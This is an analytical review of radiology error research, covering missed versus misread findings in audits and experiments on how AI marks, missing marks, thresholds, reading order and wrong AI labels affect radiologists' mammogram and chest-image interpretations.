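Brady's figure for the share of errors that are missed findings comes from a 2015 review by Bruno, Walker and Abujudeh, *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes*. A narrower range, 60 to 70 per cent, goes back at least to a 1967 monograph by the radiologist M. J. Smith. Waite and colleagues, by contrast, give 42 to 80 per cent in their 2020 review, and Kundel attributed about half of errors to perception. Most of these figures depend on a few audits of cases that radiologists brought to a conference.

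Missed findings made up a relatively low share of the errors in Renfrew's 182 conference cases. Excluding mishaps, 64 of the 126 remaining errors were false negatives, so radiologists missed and misread findings about equally often.

In *Common patterns in 558 diagnostic radiology errors* (2012), Donald and Barnard classed 447 errors from one department's discrepancy meetings as perceptual and 111 as interpretive, a split of 80 to 20.

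Misses make up 42 to 84 per cent of the errors in Kim and Mansfield's much larger collection, depending on how many of their twelve error types one counts as misses. How they chose cases matters more than how the types are grouped. Between July 2002 and January 2010 they gathered 656 examinations that were followed by a late diagnosis, according to *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. AuntMinnie gives 1,279 errors and Brady gives 1,269, but either total means about two errors per examination. Only a patient with a disease can be diagnosed late, so a healthy person whom a radiologist sent for an unnecessary scan had little chance of entering the collection, and over-reading accounts for only 1 per cent of its errors.

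In the same audit, radiologists failed again to make the diagnosis on a later examination in 196 of the 656 cases (30 per cent). Of these repeat failures, 118 were on plain radiographs. Radiographs also made up 54 per cent of the examinations on which radiologists first failed to make the diagnosis, and MRI made up 11 per cent. This does not show that radiographs are riskier, because hospitals take far more of them and the published counts do not include the total taken.

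### 254 errors in neuroradiology

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of error, *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019), covers imaging of the brain, spine, head and neck. From July 2014 to January 2016, doctors at a large US academic hospital who came across an error saved the case to a folder on the hospital's image system. Neuroradiologists discussed the cases at a confidential monthly conference, and a fellow and two specialists later reviewed each one with the patient's medical record. They kept an error only if both specialists thought the finding or diagnosis belonged in the report's conclusion and could have changed treatment.

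The audit counted 254 errors from a period in which the hospital's radiologists read 75,804 CT and MRI examinations. Radiologists had missed the finding in 190 cases (74.8 per cent) and misread it in 64 (25.2 per cent). In one missed case, a 55-year-old woman had an MRI scan for multiple sclerosis, and the radiologist did not report a bulge in the wall of the carotid artery that showed up on a later scan. In one misread case, the radiologist saw a round mass in the brain of a 17-year-old boy and called it a cavernous malformation (a cluster of abnormal small blood vessels), but it was a partly clotted aneurysm.

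Patel's group also had details of the shift for 217 of the errors. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if pace and workload were unrelated to the kind of error.

| Average for the shift | Missed findings | Misread findings | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases read per hour | 6.01 | 5.03 | 0.004 |
| Cases read in the whole shift | 42.5 | 36.7 | 0.05 |
| Cases read before the error | 23.5 | 17.9 | 0.04 |
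| Length of shift in hours | 7.3 | 7.6 | 0.45 |

Radiologists who missed a finding were reading about one case every 10 minutes, and those who misread a finding were reading about one every 12. Shift length made no clear difference, nor did working on call rather than during weekday hours.

Errors were more likely to be misreadings in three situations. An error on an MRI scan had about twice the odds of being a misreading as an error on a CT scan (odds ratio 2.10, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 4.01). Of the errors in patients with infections, inflammation or autoimmune disease, 52 per cent were misreadings, compared with less than 30 per cent in every other disease category. Errors by specialists with five years' experience or less had about twice the odds of being misreadings as errors by more experienced specialists.

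The finding about experience is the weakest. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared all four bands of experience. The result appeared only when they went back and compared the most junior band with everyone else. Only 12 specialists contributed five or more errors, three in each band, so the "less experienced" group consists largely of three people, whose personal habits could account for the result. Trainees did not differ from specialists in the kind of error they made.

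The study's main limitation is that it included no correctly read cases, so Patel's group could compare misses with misreadings but could not tell whether either became more common. Suppose radiologists make 80 misses and 20 misreadings on a set of CT scans, and 40 misses and 20 misreadings on the same number of MRI scans, which show many brain diseases more clearly. The odds that an error is a misreading rise from 20:80 to 20:40, an odds ratio of 2, even though the number of misreadings is the same. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is part of the explanation, along with MRI's greater complexity.

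Reading speed has the same problem, and it is also tied to the type of scan. Specialists usually read CT scans faster than MRI scans, so a shift with a lot of CT work will show more cases per hour. Errors on CT were also more often misses. Patel's group tested speed and scan type separately, so some of the apparent effect of speed may be due to scan type.

### Errors that nobody looks for

An audit can include an error only if someone looks at the image again or the patient's illness reveals it. At the 3 to 5 per cent rate, 75,804 examinations would have produced about 2,300 to 3,800 errors and discrepancies, many of them too minor for Patel's criteria. The hospital's folder contained 254, or one per 300 examinations. Brady cites a 2007 study in which specialist neuroradiologists re-read brain and spine CT and MRI scans that general radiologists had reported, and found major discrepancies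 in 13 per cent. The first readers were not specialists and the cases may have been harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain a rate about forty times the folder's.

Whether uncaught errors divide between missed and misread findings in the same way as caught ones depends on how each kind is discovered. Radiologists often discover a missed finding when a later scan shows the disease plainly and they go back to the earlier images, a method that *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* describes. It works well for tumours that grow. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work for the many outpatients who never have another scan.

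Misreadings can stay hidden even when there is another scan. If the first radiologist wrote "old scarring", the next one may read that before looking at the image, and repeat it. When a radiologist reports a cancer that isn't there and further tests clear the patient, few doctors would think to record the false alarm as an error. But a referring doctor can question a misreading that appears in the report. Misreadings are probably undercounted overall, mostly because of the false alarms, but none of these audits measured by how much.

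 The size of the possible distortion is easy to work out from Patel's 190 misses and 64 misreadings.

| If audits catch a miss... | The true split, missed to misread, would be |
|---|---|
| half as often as a misreading | 86 to 14 |
| as often as a misreading | 75 to 25 |
| twice as often as a misreading | 60 to 40 |
| three times as often as a misreading | 50 to 50 |

Patel's group was reassured that its split resembled earlier ones, but most of the earlier studies found errors in much the same way, so a shared bias would produce the same agreement.

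Test sets avoid the problem because the organisers know the right answers beforehand. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed three sets of 120 difficult mammogram cases, each read by about 700 breast-screening readers. The readers called 11.45 per cent of the cancers normal and 4.12 per cent benign. When they got a cancer wrong, they therefore called it normal about 74 per cent of the time, which is very close to Patel's figure for missed findings, though some of them may have noticed the cancer and dismissed it. They also raised a false alarm on 15.55 per cent of the normal cases, so in a set with equal numbers of cancers and normal cases, cancers called normal would make up only about 37 per cent of the errors.

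The three-quarters figure is therefore a fair guide to what goes wrong when a patient has a disease and the report doesn't say so, but not to errors overall, because it leaves out most false alarms. Recent discussions have not replaced it with a new measurement. At the European Congress of Radiology in 2026, Brady repeated the old estimates of a 3 to 5 per cent error rate, with missed findings making up roughly two-thirds of errors, according to DI Europe's *Radiology errors in focus* (2026). Newer counts may also be harder to get because many departments now prefer peer learning, in which colleagues discuss errors without grading whoever made them. This should encourage radiologists to admit mistakes, but it produces fewer error rates to compare.

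A department can measure its own baseline by re-reading a random sample of examinations, but it needs a large sample. At an error rate of 4 per cent, 500 re-readings would find about 20 errors. If 15 of them were misses, the true share of misses among errors could be from about 53 to 89 per cent. To estimate that share to within 5 points either way, the department would need nearly 300 errors, or about 7,200 re-readings.

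### Which conditions call for which safeguard

Brady cites evidence that errors on body CT rise substantially once a radiologist reads more than 20 cases a day, and an experiment in which radiologists detected fewer fractures at the end of a day's reporting than at the start. Yet where researchers studied shorter hours, a slower pace or fewer interruptions, the changes had a negligible effect on errors. A department might still limit workloads for other reasons, but it shouldn't count on the limit to prevent misses.

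Extra time probably helps more with some images than others. Kundel describes an experiment in which radiologists found 74 per cent of subtle lung cancers on chest films with unlimited viewing time, and 30 per cent when they saw the film for a quarter of a second. Four seconds was statistically as good as unlimited time. But an MRI examination can have hundreds of images, and a radiologist in a hurry may never look properly at some of them.

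Checklists and fixed search patterns are another common suggestion, which Patel and colleagues repeat, but there is little evidence that they help with plain films. In a study that the 2020 review by Waite and colleagues describes, students who had learned a systematic search pattern looked at more of each chest radiograph than other students but interpreted the films no better. Expert radiologists don't follow a fixed pattern on plain films. The reviewers think a set order may be more useful for CT and MRI, where a reader can easily skip an organ. Kundel thought bad lighting and glare were the most common avoidable cause of detection errors, and recommended adjusting the lights and using the zoom.

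The most important safeguard against missed findings is a second search of the image by a person or system that doesn't rely on the first report. If a department can do this for only some examinations, Patel's results suggest starting with those near the end of a long list that a radiologist read quickly.

A second search does little for a radiologist who has found an abnormality but doesn't know what it is. She needs more knowledge or information. For an MRI scan with possible inflammation, that could come from a specialist's second opinion or a meeting with the doctors treating the patient. Patel and colleagues propose both, but admit that there is less evidence for measures against misreading than for measures against misses. Brady reports that training people to notice their own biases did not reduce diagnostic errors where it was tried in other branches of medicine.

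Better clinical information helps a little. In a 1997 study that Brady cites, five experienced radiologists interpreted 77 per cent of radiographs correctly without the patient's history and 80 per cent with it. A history can also mislead by steering the radiologist towards the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis. To get the benefit without the harm, Kundel suggests reaching a conclusion from the images alone, then reading the history, looking again and revising the conclusion if necessary. Similarly, comparing the new scan with the old images before reading the old report would help with the repeated errors in Kim and Mansfield's audit.

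Department rules are most useful for errors that involve neither perception nor judgement. In Renfrew's audit, seven such errors happened because staff had not followed an established routine, and in nine cases the department introduced a new routine after a complication. Renfrew and his co-authors concluded that rules had less effect on errors of perception and interpretation.

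## Guarding against missed findings: marks, silence and reading order

An AI reader can provide the independent second search that guards against missed findings, but the patient gets two full searches only if the radiologist still does her own. The AI's marks may lead her to a cancer she would have missed, but when it marks nothing, she may stop looking or dismiss a shadow she was unsure about.

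### Earlier software for mammograms

Engineers began serious work in the mid-1980s on software that marks suspicious places on mammograms, and in 1998 the FDA approved the first commercial system for computer-aided detection, or CAD. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay for its use. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that by 2010 radiologists were using CAD on about 74 per cent of US mammograms. Large registry studies then found no significant improvement in accuracy after clinics adopted it.

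The review attributes this mainly to false marks. The software made between one and two per case, which is 250 to 500 for every woman with cancer if 4 in 1,000 screened women have the disease. In a study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, radiologists rejected 97.4 per cent of the marks. They would otherwise have recalled most of the women, but someone who rejects 97 marks in 100 can easily reject one that is on a cancer. CAD still looked worthwhile in that study, because the radiologists found 19.5 per cent more cancers after its introduction and their recall rate rose only from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent.

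Other tests were less favourable. In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 negative screens from women who later developed interval cancers. The software marked the cancer in 16 of those 31 cases, but it also marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women. With its help, the radiologists' detection rate rose from 32 to 42 per cent, and their recall rate for healthy women rose from 17 to 24 per cent. Across all readings, that meant 58 more detections and 118 more false recalls, in a set where about a quarter of the women had cancer.

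Software that fails to mark a cancer can also make readers more likely to miss it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which one group read mammograms with CAD and another without. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, 21 per cent of readers with CAD reported it, against 46 per cent without.

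The FDA had anticipated this and required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before looking at the marks, and not to disregard a finding because CAD had left it unmarked. The reading-order rule was therefore already in place when the registry studies found no benefit. It could not reduce the number of false marks, and we cannot tell from the registry results how closely radiologists followed it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane blames the way the profession evaluated CAD, deployed it and read alongside it.

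### When the AI misses the cancer

Modern software is much better than CAD, but experienced readers can still be misled when it fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same 60 six weeks later with software from Lunit, which scored each suspicious region up to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. Biopsies or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

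The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It put false marks on the images of 14 healthy women and left those of 6 others unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI, or from ten cancers found to five or six. That is a fall of 32 percentage points, or 45 per cent of their unaided sensitivity. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, understates it as a 32 per cent difference.

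Among the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases, a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did with the AI. A reader can take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance, so a low-scoring mark may affect readers more like no mark than like a warning.

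The eye tracker recorded fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. Fixations also became slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but accounts of the study disagree about where. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations in the cancers that the AI missed. The team's abstract reports them in the cases with false marks, and Hall quotes a sentence from the full paper that agrees, describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The abstract is more reliable, so the shorter fixations probably reflect readers dismissing false marks quickly.

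Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right place and so did not detect the cancers. That is plausible, but one fewer pause in 30 seconds is a small change compared with the loss of four or five cancers in 14. Readers may have looked straight at some of these cancers and misread them because they trusted the absence of a mark. Separating such misreadings from missed findings would take a record of how long each reader looked at each cancer, because an average over the whole image can't distinguish them.

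All ten readers did the unaided round first, which is a weakness of the study. Remembering some cases would probably have raised their scores in the second round, so memory is a poor explanation for the fall. A better explanation is that readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, which would have led them to find fewer cancers and pass more healthy women. That is the pattern in the two groups of AI errors. The researchers could have tested this by having half the readers start with the AI, or by having another group read unaided twice. Alberdi's group found a similar loss in an experiment that compared separate sets of readers, so session order cannot explain that result. The AI's silence is therefore likely to be responsible for much of the fall, though perhaps not all 32 points.

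The mix of cases matters even more for anyone who wants to apply the result. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. It missed 35 per cent of the cancers, which is by design and says little about how often it would miss one in a clinic. The loss of 32 points applies only to the cancers that an AI fails to mark. Its effect on all cancers is roughly:

change in sensitivity = (1 − q) × g − q × 32

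Here q is the share of cancers the AI fails to mark, and g is the gain, in percentage points, on the cancers it does mark. If the AI fails to mark 10 per cent of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points on the others is enough to break even. If it fails to mark 35 per cent, as in this test, the gain has to be about 17 points. The 32 is uncertain. The readers in this study had little experience of working with AI, and the figure could be larger in a clinic where readers had come to trust the software.

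### When marks lead the eye to the cancer

A similar experiment a year earlier found a benefit. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without an AI. Half of the women had cancer. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy one. It rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1, but either change could be due to chance. Reading time was about 30 seconds with or without the AI.

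The radiologists looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and at less of the breast overall, with fixations covering 9.5 per cent of it instead of 11.1.

That change in search helps when the AI has marked the cancer and does harm when it hasn't, so both studies can be right. Gommers's team measured the average effect of an AI that was mostly right, while Taib's team singled out the cases it got wrong. If the AI in Gommers's study had failed to mark 10 per cent of the cancers, and the radiologists had lost 32 points of sensitivity on those, a gain of nearly 10 points on the rest would still have left them 5.5 points better overall. In an editorial, the attention researcher Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the AI did better alone on these images than the radiologists did with its help, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast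 on mammo*.

The display also differed in Gommers's study, where radiologists could see the AI's risk category for the whole examination but saw its marks only after clicking a button. According to Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, the researchers think that most radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions after the click. This could have limited the harm when the AI left a finding unmarked, although a low risk category can reassure a reader before she has looked at anything. Gommers thought that low risk categories did reassure radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases (quoted in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 2025).

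The narrower search may cause readers to miss findings. In eye-tracking studies, readers who covered more of the image were more likely to detect lung nodules, according to the review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*. Outside medicine, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) report in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that cues can lead people to end a search early.

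But marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, once with simulated AI boxes and once without. When the box was in the right place, they reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without it, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The boxes may have freed them to check the rest of the image, or made them more careful.

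The individual results are more worrying than the averages. Twelve films showed a nodule but had no AI box. One radiologist, with five years' experience, found eight of these nodules without the AI and two with it, and also accepted most of the false boxes. The other two radiologists found slightly more with the AI than without it. Three readers and 12 films are too few for a general estimate, but a department that looked only at its average would not notice if one of its readers stopped searching where the AI drew no box.

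Disease was far more common in all of these test sets than in a screening clinic. Wolfe put the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening at about 0.4 per cent, and noted that readers miss more targets as targets become rarer. None of the experiments reproduced that rarity, or the resulting long runs of cases in which the AI correctly marks nothing.

### Boxes, labels and the patient's file

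How the software presents a result also affects how much harm a wrong one does. Bernstein's group told six radiologists that they were testing several AI programs for chest radiographs. There was no AI, and a member of the team had chosen every result. The radiologists read the same 90 films four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The fake AI was right about 78 of the 90 patients, but labeled four with cancer "normal" and eight healthy ones "abnormal". The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the story.

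The table gives the radiologists' errors on the 12 films where the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Cancers not sent for CT | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result with no box, kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result with no box, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result with a box, kept in the patient's file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results clearly misled the radiologists. The size of the effect is less certain, because five radiologists reading four cancers produced only 20 readings per condition, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

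When the AI drew a box around whatever it called abnormal, radiologists missed fewer cancers on the films it had called normal, which had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the marked films, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last.

The researchers varied the order of the "kept" and "deleted" sessions between radiologists to make the comparison fairer. Radiologists sent more healthy patients for CT when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. They may have been reluctant to contradict a machine on the record in case it was right. The difference was only 5.5 points, though, and nobody in the experiment could be sued. This result is a poor reason to delete the AI's output, which a hospital needs to work out later what kind of error occurred.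 Where the law allows, a hospital could store the output in a separate quality record.

False alarms from the AI did a lot of harm in this experiment, while Taib's readers coped well with false marks. One difference is that the fake AI gave only a verdict of "abnormal", without a score that would have let radiologists discount it. The advice to radiologists in Hall's article on Taib's study, that false-positive marks pose a comparatively low risk to their judgement, is too optimistic as a general rule. For lung screening with CT, the review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* found that AI assistance raised trained radiologists' sensitivity for nodules that need action by 5 to 13 percentage points and lowered their specificity by 3 to 6.

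### What a lower threshold costs

The obvious way to leave fewer cancers unmarked is to lower the AI's threshold so that it marks more. Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to choose thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked without increasing the number of marks. Better software could do both, but lowering the threshold on the same software never reduces the number of marks and usually increases it.

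In the earlier example of 1,000 chest radiographs, the AI marks four more cancers at the lower of the two thresholds, but it also makes 69 more false marks, or about 17 for each additional cancer. In a screening clinic where 4 people in 1,000 have cancer, the same change of threshold would add nearly 90 false marks for each additional cancer.

Wolfe gave a more extreme example from the Gommers study, where a threshold low enough to catch every cancer in the images would have flagged half of the healthy women. At a prevalence of 0.4 per cent, that is about 500 healthy women flagged for every four with cancer, and radiologists would soon dismiss the marks as routinely as they dismissed those from CAD.

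Readings also take longer when the AI shows more marks. In Taib's study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Some of the difference is probably due to the images, since a breast with four suspicious places is harder to read with or without software.

Lowering the threshold also shifts the problem of silence to findings that score just below the new threshold. In an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding on X-rays of dogs. A red triangle marked any finding to which the AI gave a confidence of 60 per cent or more. The eleven radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings scored from 60 to 65 and 20 per cent of those scored from 55 to 59. The other eight, who saw the results only after giving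 a provisional answer, reported 40 and 25 per cent.

Findings with higher scores were probably a little more obvious, which would explain some of the gap in both groups. But although both groups could eventually see the score, the gap was 28 points for readers who saw the triangles from the start and 15 for the others, so the triangles themselves had an effect. Wherever a hospital sets its threshold, some cancers will score just below it, and readers will tend to underrate them.

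A mark on an additional cancer draws the radiologist's attention to it and also removes the false reassurance that a missing mark could give. But a hospital can't choose a threshold from the software's sensitivity alone. It should ask the manufacturer how many false marks come with each additional true mark at the hospital's own cancer prevalence, then decide how many false marks its radiologists can examine properly.

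### Reading with the AI first, alongside or afterwards

The hospital can also choose when the radiologist sees the marks. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes three arrangements. When the AI is the first reader, the radiologist checks only what it has found. When it is a concurrent reader, she sees its results while she interprets the image. When it is a second reader, she sees its results after she has interpreted the image herself. The table compares what the evidence suggests about each.

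| Order | Search | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Starts at the marks, and may end there | Shortest if she checks only the marks | Higher |
| AI alongside | Goes quickly to the marks; the rest of the image may get more attention or less | Often shorter than with the AI afterwards | Usually somewhat higher |
| AI afterwards | A full search, then a second look at the marked places | Longer on CT; no longer in one X-ray experiment | No higher in a laboratory test; often higher on CT |

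When an AI reads first, the radiologist will miss any finding it fails to mark unless she also searches the images herself. When the society published its guide in 2023, no software had a licence to read first in clinical work. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes a test of a human version in the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial. Radiographers, who are trained to take the images, marked lung nodules on CT scans, and radiologists reviewed the marks and then searched for other nodules. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 77.5 to 90.8 per cent, and their average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, but false detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Because the radiologists still searched for more nodules after reviewing the marks, the result does not support having them check only the marks.

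Radiologists usually save time when they read with the AI alongside. The European guide reports that on chest CT they read faster this way than with AI as a second reader, with only minimally poorer performance. The evidence is thin, though. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung-nodule detection on CT. AI as a second reader added about 78 seconds per scan and AI alongside saved about 11, but both figures were so uncertain that neither differed reliably from zero. False positives per scan rose in four of the five studies that counted them. The studies date from 2010 to 2022, so much of the software is old.

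*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* directly compares reading orders in laboratory searches for rare cancers. People missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When they could call up the marks on request, they seldom did, so a hospital that makes its AI optional may get little from it.

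The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study spent about 190 seconds per image on average, whether they saw the AI's answer from the start or only after giving a provisional answer of their own. Their times varied so widely, though, that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Accuracy was also much the same, at 91 per cent with the AI from the start and 90 per cent with it afterwards. Radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answer after seeing the AI's, which limits how much any second reader can help.

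### An alert for what the report leaves out

*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, a research system that acts as a second reader for chest radiographs and alerts the radiologist only to what she seems to have left out. She first reads the film and draws a box around each abnormality. The software then searches the film, draws its own boxes and shows her any that don't overlap one of hers. It doesn't name a disease, because radiologists often disagree about labels even when they agree that something is there. She can accept or reject each suggestion.

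The researchers had no collection of real misses, so they simulated them. They took films on which radiologists had already outlined the abnormalities and deleted one outline at random from about 30 per cent of the abnormal films. RADAR found 204 of the 263 deleted abnormalities, a recall, or sensitivity, of 0.78. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that were right, was 0.44, so it also made about 260 false suggestions.

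These figures probably overstate how well RADAR would work in practice. Every "missed" abnormality in the test was one that a radiologist had noticed, and real misses are likely to be fainter. Misses were also common in the test, at about 15 per 100 films. If radiologists missed something on 3 films in 100, and RADAR made the same number of false suggestions, only about one suggestion in seven would be right. No radiologist has yet used RADAR in a study, so nobody knows how patiently they would check its suggestions if most of them were wrong.

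The researchers also tried to reduce false suggestions by adding a filter that removed films it classified as normal. Precision rose to 0.48, but recall fell to 0.69. At those rates, the filter avoided roughly 60 false suggestions but discarded about 23 real missed findings, and the researchers left it out.

RADAR can catch only missed findings, not misread ones. If the radiologist draws a box around the grey patch on the film of the man with the cough and calls it a scar, the software's box overlaps hers and it raises no alert. RADAR also depends on her drawing boxes, which radiologists don't normally do when they dictate a report. She would have to do this extra work, or the hospital would need more software to work out from her text where each finding is.

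### Choosing an arrangement

For mammograms and plain radiographs, it is best for the radiologist to read the image unaided before seeing the AI's marks. An unaided search takes seconds or a few minutes, and it is the only protection against a cancer the AI has failed to mark. Pesapane gives trainees the same advice: "Form your reading before you open the AI output." The workstation should enforce this order by hiding the marks, and any risk category, until the radiologist has saved a draft. It can't make her search carefully, though, and she may come to rely on the marks she knows are coming.

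The choice is harder for CT, because a full second look takes longer and a radiologist can easily pass over a slice. If a department can't have radiologists read every scan unaided first, a reasonable compromise, based on the radiographer study, may be for the radiologist to check the marks and then search the whole scan for anything else, while the workstation records whether she has scrolled through every slice. The department should expect more false alarms.

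Boxes should be easy to turn off. A mark on the image captures attention and can cover tissue that a reader needs to see (Patterson and Kunar, 2024, *The message matters*).

When the software marks nothing, it also needs to display something more specific than a blank screen or the word "normal". If it looks for lung nodules with a threshold of 50, a message such as "no suspected nodule scored 50 or more" shows both the target and the threshold. This message should be clearly different from "this software does not look for nodules" and "the software could not process this image".

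## When the AI offers a diagnosis or an explanation

Suppose a radiologist notices a grey patch behind a rib and types "scar or early cancer" into her draft. The AI has also found the patch and labels it "scar, low suspicion". She found the patch unaided because the AI's marks were hidden until she finished her own search, but hiding them does not help her decide whether the patient needs a CT scan.

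A scar and a small cancer can look alike on a chest X-ray, and looking at the patch for longer won't settle which it is. Under Bayes' rule, an image changes the relative probability of two diagnoses only if it is more typical of one than of the other. If scars and small cancers produce patches like this equally often, a second look at the same film leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the 1978 eye-tracking experiment, long looks often didn't prevent errors either.

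The label also gives her a reason to stop thinking about the patch. When the AI marks nothing, a shadow she has noticed is still unexplained, whereas the label "scar" gives her an explanation that will often be right.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Several experiments on wrong AI labels have used mammograms, because breast radiologists grade them on a standard scale of suspicion called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign. Category 3 means probably benign and usually leads to an early repeat examination, while 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. Researchers can make the AI's label wrong by a known amount by changing the category.

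The trainee figures given earlier, about 80 per cent correct with right advice and 20 per cent with wrong advice, come from an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

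The gap between those percentages overstates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. If an inexperienced reader would have graded 60 per cent correctly alone, wrong suggestions caused about 40 points of the 60-point gap, and help from right ones accounts for the other 20. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real product.

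A wrong label can also lead readers to mistake a normal structure for disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the software marked harmless variations as aneurysms, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

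### Wrong advice before and after a first reading

The best protection against missed findings was for the radiologist to search the image before seeing the AI's marks. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same order protects against wrong labels. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists worked first unaided, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that contributed most to the AI's output.

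The researchers secretly shifted the AI's category by one step on 30 per cent of the mammograms, which gave each of the six radiologists 60 altered cases, or 360 readings in total per session. In half of these readings the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding, and in the other half after an initial reading. The table gives the number of readings in which the wrong category misled her, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

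| When the radiologist saw the wrong category | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| After an initial reading | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

Having radiologists read the image before seeing the AI's category made almost no difference. The comparison may even make reading first look better than it was, because the two rows count different things. When the AI's category came first, some radiologists who accepted a wrong category would probably have chosen it without the AI. When the AI's category came second, the researchers counted only cases in which the radiologist gave up a correct first impression, so the AI caused nearly all of those 61 errors.

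Pesapane's group calls this second effect anchoring, a word psychologists normally use for staying too close to the first information one receives. In that sense, a radiologist anchored on her own first reading would have kept her right answer and rejected the AI's wrong one. Asking radiologists to commit to a reading before they see the AI's relies on this ordinary kind of anchoring to hold them to it, and here that failed about a third of the time.

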